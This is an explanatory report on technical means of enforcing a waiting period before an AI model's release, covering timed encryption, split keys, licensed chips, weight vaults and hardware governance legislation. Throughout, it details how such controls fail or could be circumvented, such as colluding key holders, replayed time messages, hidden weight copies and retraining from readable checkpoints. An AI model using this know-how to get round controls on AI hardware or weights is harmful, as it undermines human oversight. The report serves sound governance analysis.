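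A company could use a VDF to prove that a checkpoint is at least 30 days old. It would start the calculation from the checkpoint's hash and present the finished proof 30 days later. But Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues warn that hardware ten times as fast would be a serious problem for this dating method. A company with such hardware could make a three-day-old checkpoint look 30 days old. Filing the hash with an auditor gives a more accurate date with less effort.

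The larger problem is that a VDF blocks nothing and, like a filed hash, can't show whether anyone used the model in the meantime.

### Splitting the key among outsiders

Rivest and colleagues recommended using trusted agents when the exact hour matters. These are people or organizations that keep a key secret until the agreed date. A single agent has the weakness that Schelling saw in the buyer's bet, because anyone who wants early access will pressure that agent. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides the key among several agents.

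Suppose the key is the number 7. Its owner draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 5, with each step. Three holders each receive one height from the line, which is 12 after one step, 17 after two and 22 after three. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the starting height. One holder knows only one point, and a line from any possible key could pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and remainders, and they replace the line with a curve when more than two holders must cooperate.

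Requiring more holders makes early release less likely but a lockout more likely. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure during the wait and a separate 10% chance of losing their share.

| Who can rebuild the key? | Chance that it gets out early | Chance that nobody can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
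| Only all 5 together | 0.001% | 41% |

The figures that make three of five look like a good choice are valid only if the holders fail independently. Five holders in one country might all receive the same court order, just as all the clocks in a time lock share the same oil.

*tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, describes a working system that releases decryption keys on a schedule. It uses the League of Entropy, a network that had 23 members when the paper was written, including companies, universities and foundations. Every 30 seconds, at least a required minimum of members jointly sign the number of the current round. Their signature is also the key that decrypts anything anyone has encrypted for that round, so a 30-day lock would use the round 86,400 rounds ahead.

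The members don't hold the locked files or know they exist. They sign each number when its turn comes, so nobody has to consider a request about a particular file. Faster hardware doesn't shorten the delay, which depends on the members' clocks.

The arrangement fails if enough members collude. drand's *Timelock Encryption*, part of the documentation for the network's software, warns that they could produce every future signature and so open everything locked to any future date. They could do this without leaving a public trace. A guard may hear a burglar drilling into a vault, but outsiders might never learn that the members had shared a key with an AI company.

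drand's *Security model* assumes that fewer than half the members are malicious. That seems reasonable for a lottery or a sealed bid. It is less certain for a frontier model, because a government that wanted early access could put far more pressure on the members than a gambler could. A future quantum computer could also break the encryption, but drand's *Security assessment of tlock* expects the system to be safe for about five years, which is ample for a wait of weeks.

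### Chips that need permission to run

A secure chip could hold the whole key and release it on the right date, if it could tell the time reliably. A clock inside the chip needs constant power and may drift. The chip could instead accept time messages that a trusted outsider has signed, so nobody else can forge a later date. An insider might still replay an old message, but that would only make the chip keep the key for longer.

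For a licence that expires, the danger runs the other way. An owner who can stop the clock or replay old messages can keep the licence alive indefinitely. To prevent replays, the chip can send a new random number with each request and accept only a signed answer that contains it.

Most designs for licensed AI chips measure the amount of computing done, so they don't need a clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting governments impose a pause by declining to renew such licences.

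*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or the routing of its data.

1. A block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an outside authorizer.

2. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number and returns it as a licence.

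3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds to its allowance.

4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, that part of the chip stops.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip stays disabled unless somebody adds to the allowance. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

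An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas in most computer security finding one weakness is enough. In the main design, the chip also holds no secret to steal, because the public key can check signatures but cannot create them.

The authorizer's private key is a better target, since whoever has it can issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, also treats the key that signs the licences as the real source of authority. As with signed software, the company must not hold that key or control the people who do.

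An allowance of work also does not expire on a particular date. A licence for a week of continuous use would last 168 days if the owner kept the chip switched on but ran it for only an hour a day. That would undermine a ban that starts on a fixed date. A waiting period instead requires permission to start on a fixed date, and the authorizer can ensure this by waiting until then to sign the licence.

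The more serious problem is that the licence unlocks the chip for any use. The company needs its chips to run the old model during the wait, and the same licence would let it run the new one. Petrie suggests future versions could license particular weights. But training changes the weights at every step, so a chip could not be restricted to an approved set during training. Late in training, developers also run the model on practice tasks and reward good results, which looks much like ordinary use.

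*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could apply more detailed rules, such as requiring a licence only for very large training runs. A second processor in a tamper-proof case would check all the data going to and from the AI chip. The design would still need a rule for distinguishing between training, safety testing and forbidden research.

### A vault holds the only copy

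Encrypting a model's weights does not lock out a developer that keeps another, readable copy. Closing a bank vault shuts everyone out because the gold can be in only one place, but weights can be copied. The developer creates them in readable form on its own computers and saves checkpoints throughout training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

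A cryptographic test can prove that someone has a file, but this kind of test can't prove that a company doesn't have one, because the company could keep a copy on a drive it doesn't disclose. In the "proof of replication" that Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues describe, a server stores a specially encoded copy of a file that takes a long time to compute. The checker asks for random pieces of the copy and expects them at once. A server that has deleted half of the copy has a 50% chance of being caught on each request, and a 99.9% chance of being caught within ten requests.

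Puzzles and timed keys therefore delay only people who have never had a readable copy. A developer could send encrypted weights to its partners and let the League of Entropy's signature unlock them on June 1. Once the weights were sent, not even the developer could stop the release. If testers found a dangerous fault on May 20, the partners could still decrypt the model on June 1.

A lock that binds the developer itself would need at least three things.

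The chips would have to encrypt every checkpoint from the start of training, under a key that the company never holds, and decrypt the weights only inside themselves. If encryption starts late, the company may be able to get around the lock sooner by retraining from its last readable checkpoint. Suppose training takes 100 days and the wait is 30. With a readable checkpoint from day 95, the company could repeat the last five days and get an equivalent model, so the forcing time would be five days. If its newest readable checkpoint were from day 60, repeating the work would take 40 days, which is longer than the wait. Encryption would therefore have to begin by day 70 at the latest, and earlier if the company could speed up the repeat with more chips. Even then, the company might find the day-60 checkpoint useful without further training.

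There must be no other copies of the model, including backups, compressed versions and copies on engineers' test machines. Inspectors can search for copies and logs can record when somebody makes one, but neither method is enough to show that none exists.

If outsiders control the delay through a lock on the computing hardware, the lock has to cover every chip that could run the model, including old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and nobody scrapped the old chips, those sold before the locks appeared would still supply about 3.6% of the total four years later, which is more than enough to run a finished model.

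If a model's key stays hidden for 30 days, safety testers can't use the model either, which defeats one of the main purposes of waiting. To allow testing during the wait, the testers' machines would have to decrypt the weights without letting researchers use them, so an outsider would have to control those machines as well.

### How far away is the hardware?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware. The table shows those most relevant to a waiting period.

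| Method | Ansari's rating | What it could do for a waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Search for unlocked chips and stray copies |
| Refusal of access by a cloud provider | Deployable now | Keep a new model off rented chips |
| Protected areas on AI chips that prove what is running | Requires research and development | Keep the weights encrypted outside the chip |
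| Chips that stop without a licence | Requires research and development | Let an outsider withhold permission |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative | Prevent one party from giving in alone |

"Requires research and development" means a method is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If a firm began in December 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is at least five years after July 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

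Current chips have some of the features such a delay would need. The H100 contains keys that Nvidia fuses into it during manufacture, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can give an outsider a signed report on its state. But Ansari, relying on work from 2025, notes that the H100's protected area could not span several chips, while frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia had said a later generation would support protected areas that span several chips.

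Protected areas also have a poor record against determined attackers. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version, SGX, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detection, rather than chips that nobody can break. In the earlier test of forcing time and response time, this approach shortens the response time.

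The obstacles are also commercial and political. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches". Congress is considering a more modest control, the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling by verifying where advanced chips are. Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could build this location check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

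Lawmakers considered adding the bill and two others to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, three chip-export bills cleared the last hurdle to being added.

Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act would do little for waiting periods. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the committee version, which applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad and so would not cover an American developer's domestic data centers. That version also counts periodic inspections as a security mechanism.

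For now, the closest substitute for a locked chip is a computer owned by another company. AI companies rent many of their chips from cloud providers, which can already refuse a customer access. A provider could store the new model's weights and let only approved testers run them until the wait ended. It would also have to stop the developer from taking a copy elsewhere.

A slow network connection would help with that. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at a million bits a second, copying the whole model would take 185 days. Testers could still read the model's answers over such a connection, since text takes up little space. The provider would also need guards, because an employee could carry the model out on a drive, and its managers would have to be willing to refuse one of their largest customers.
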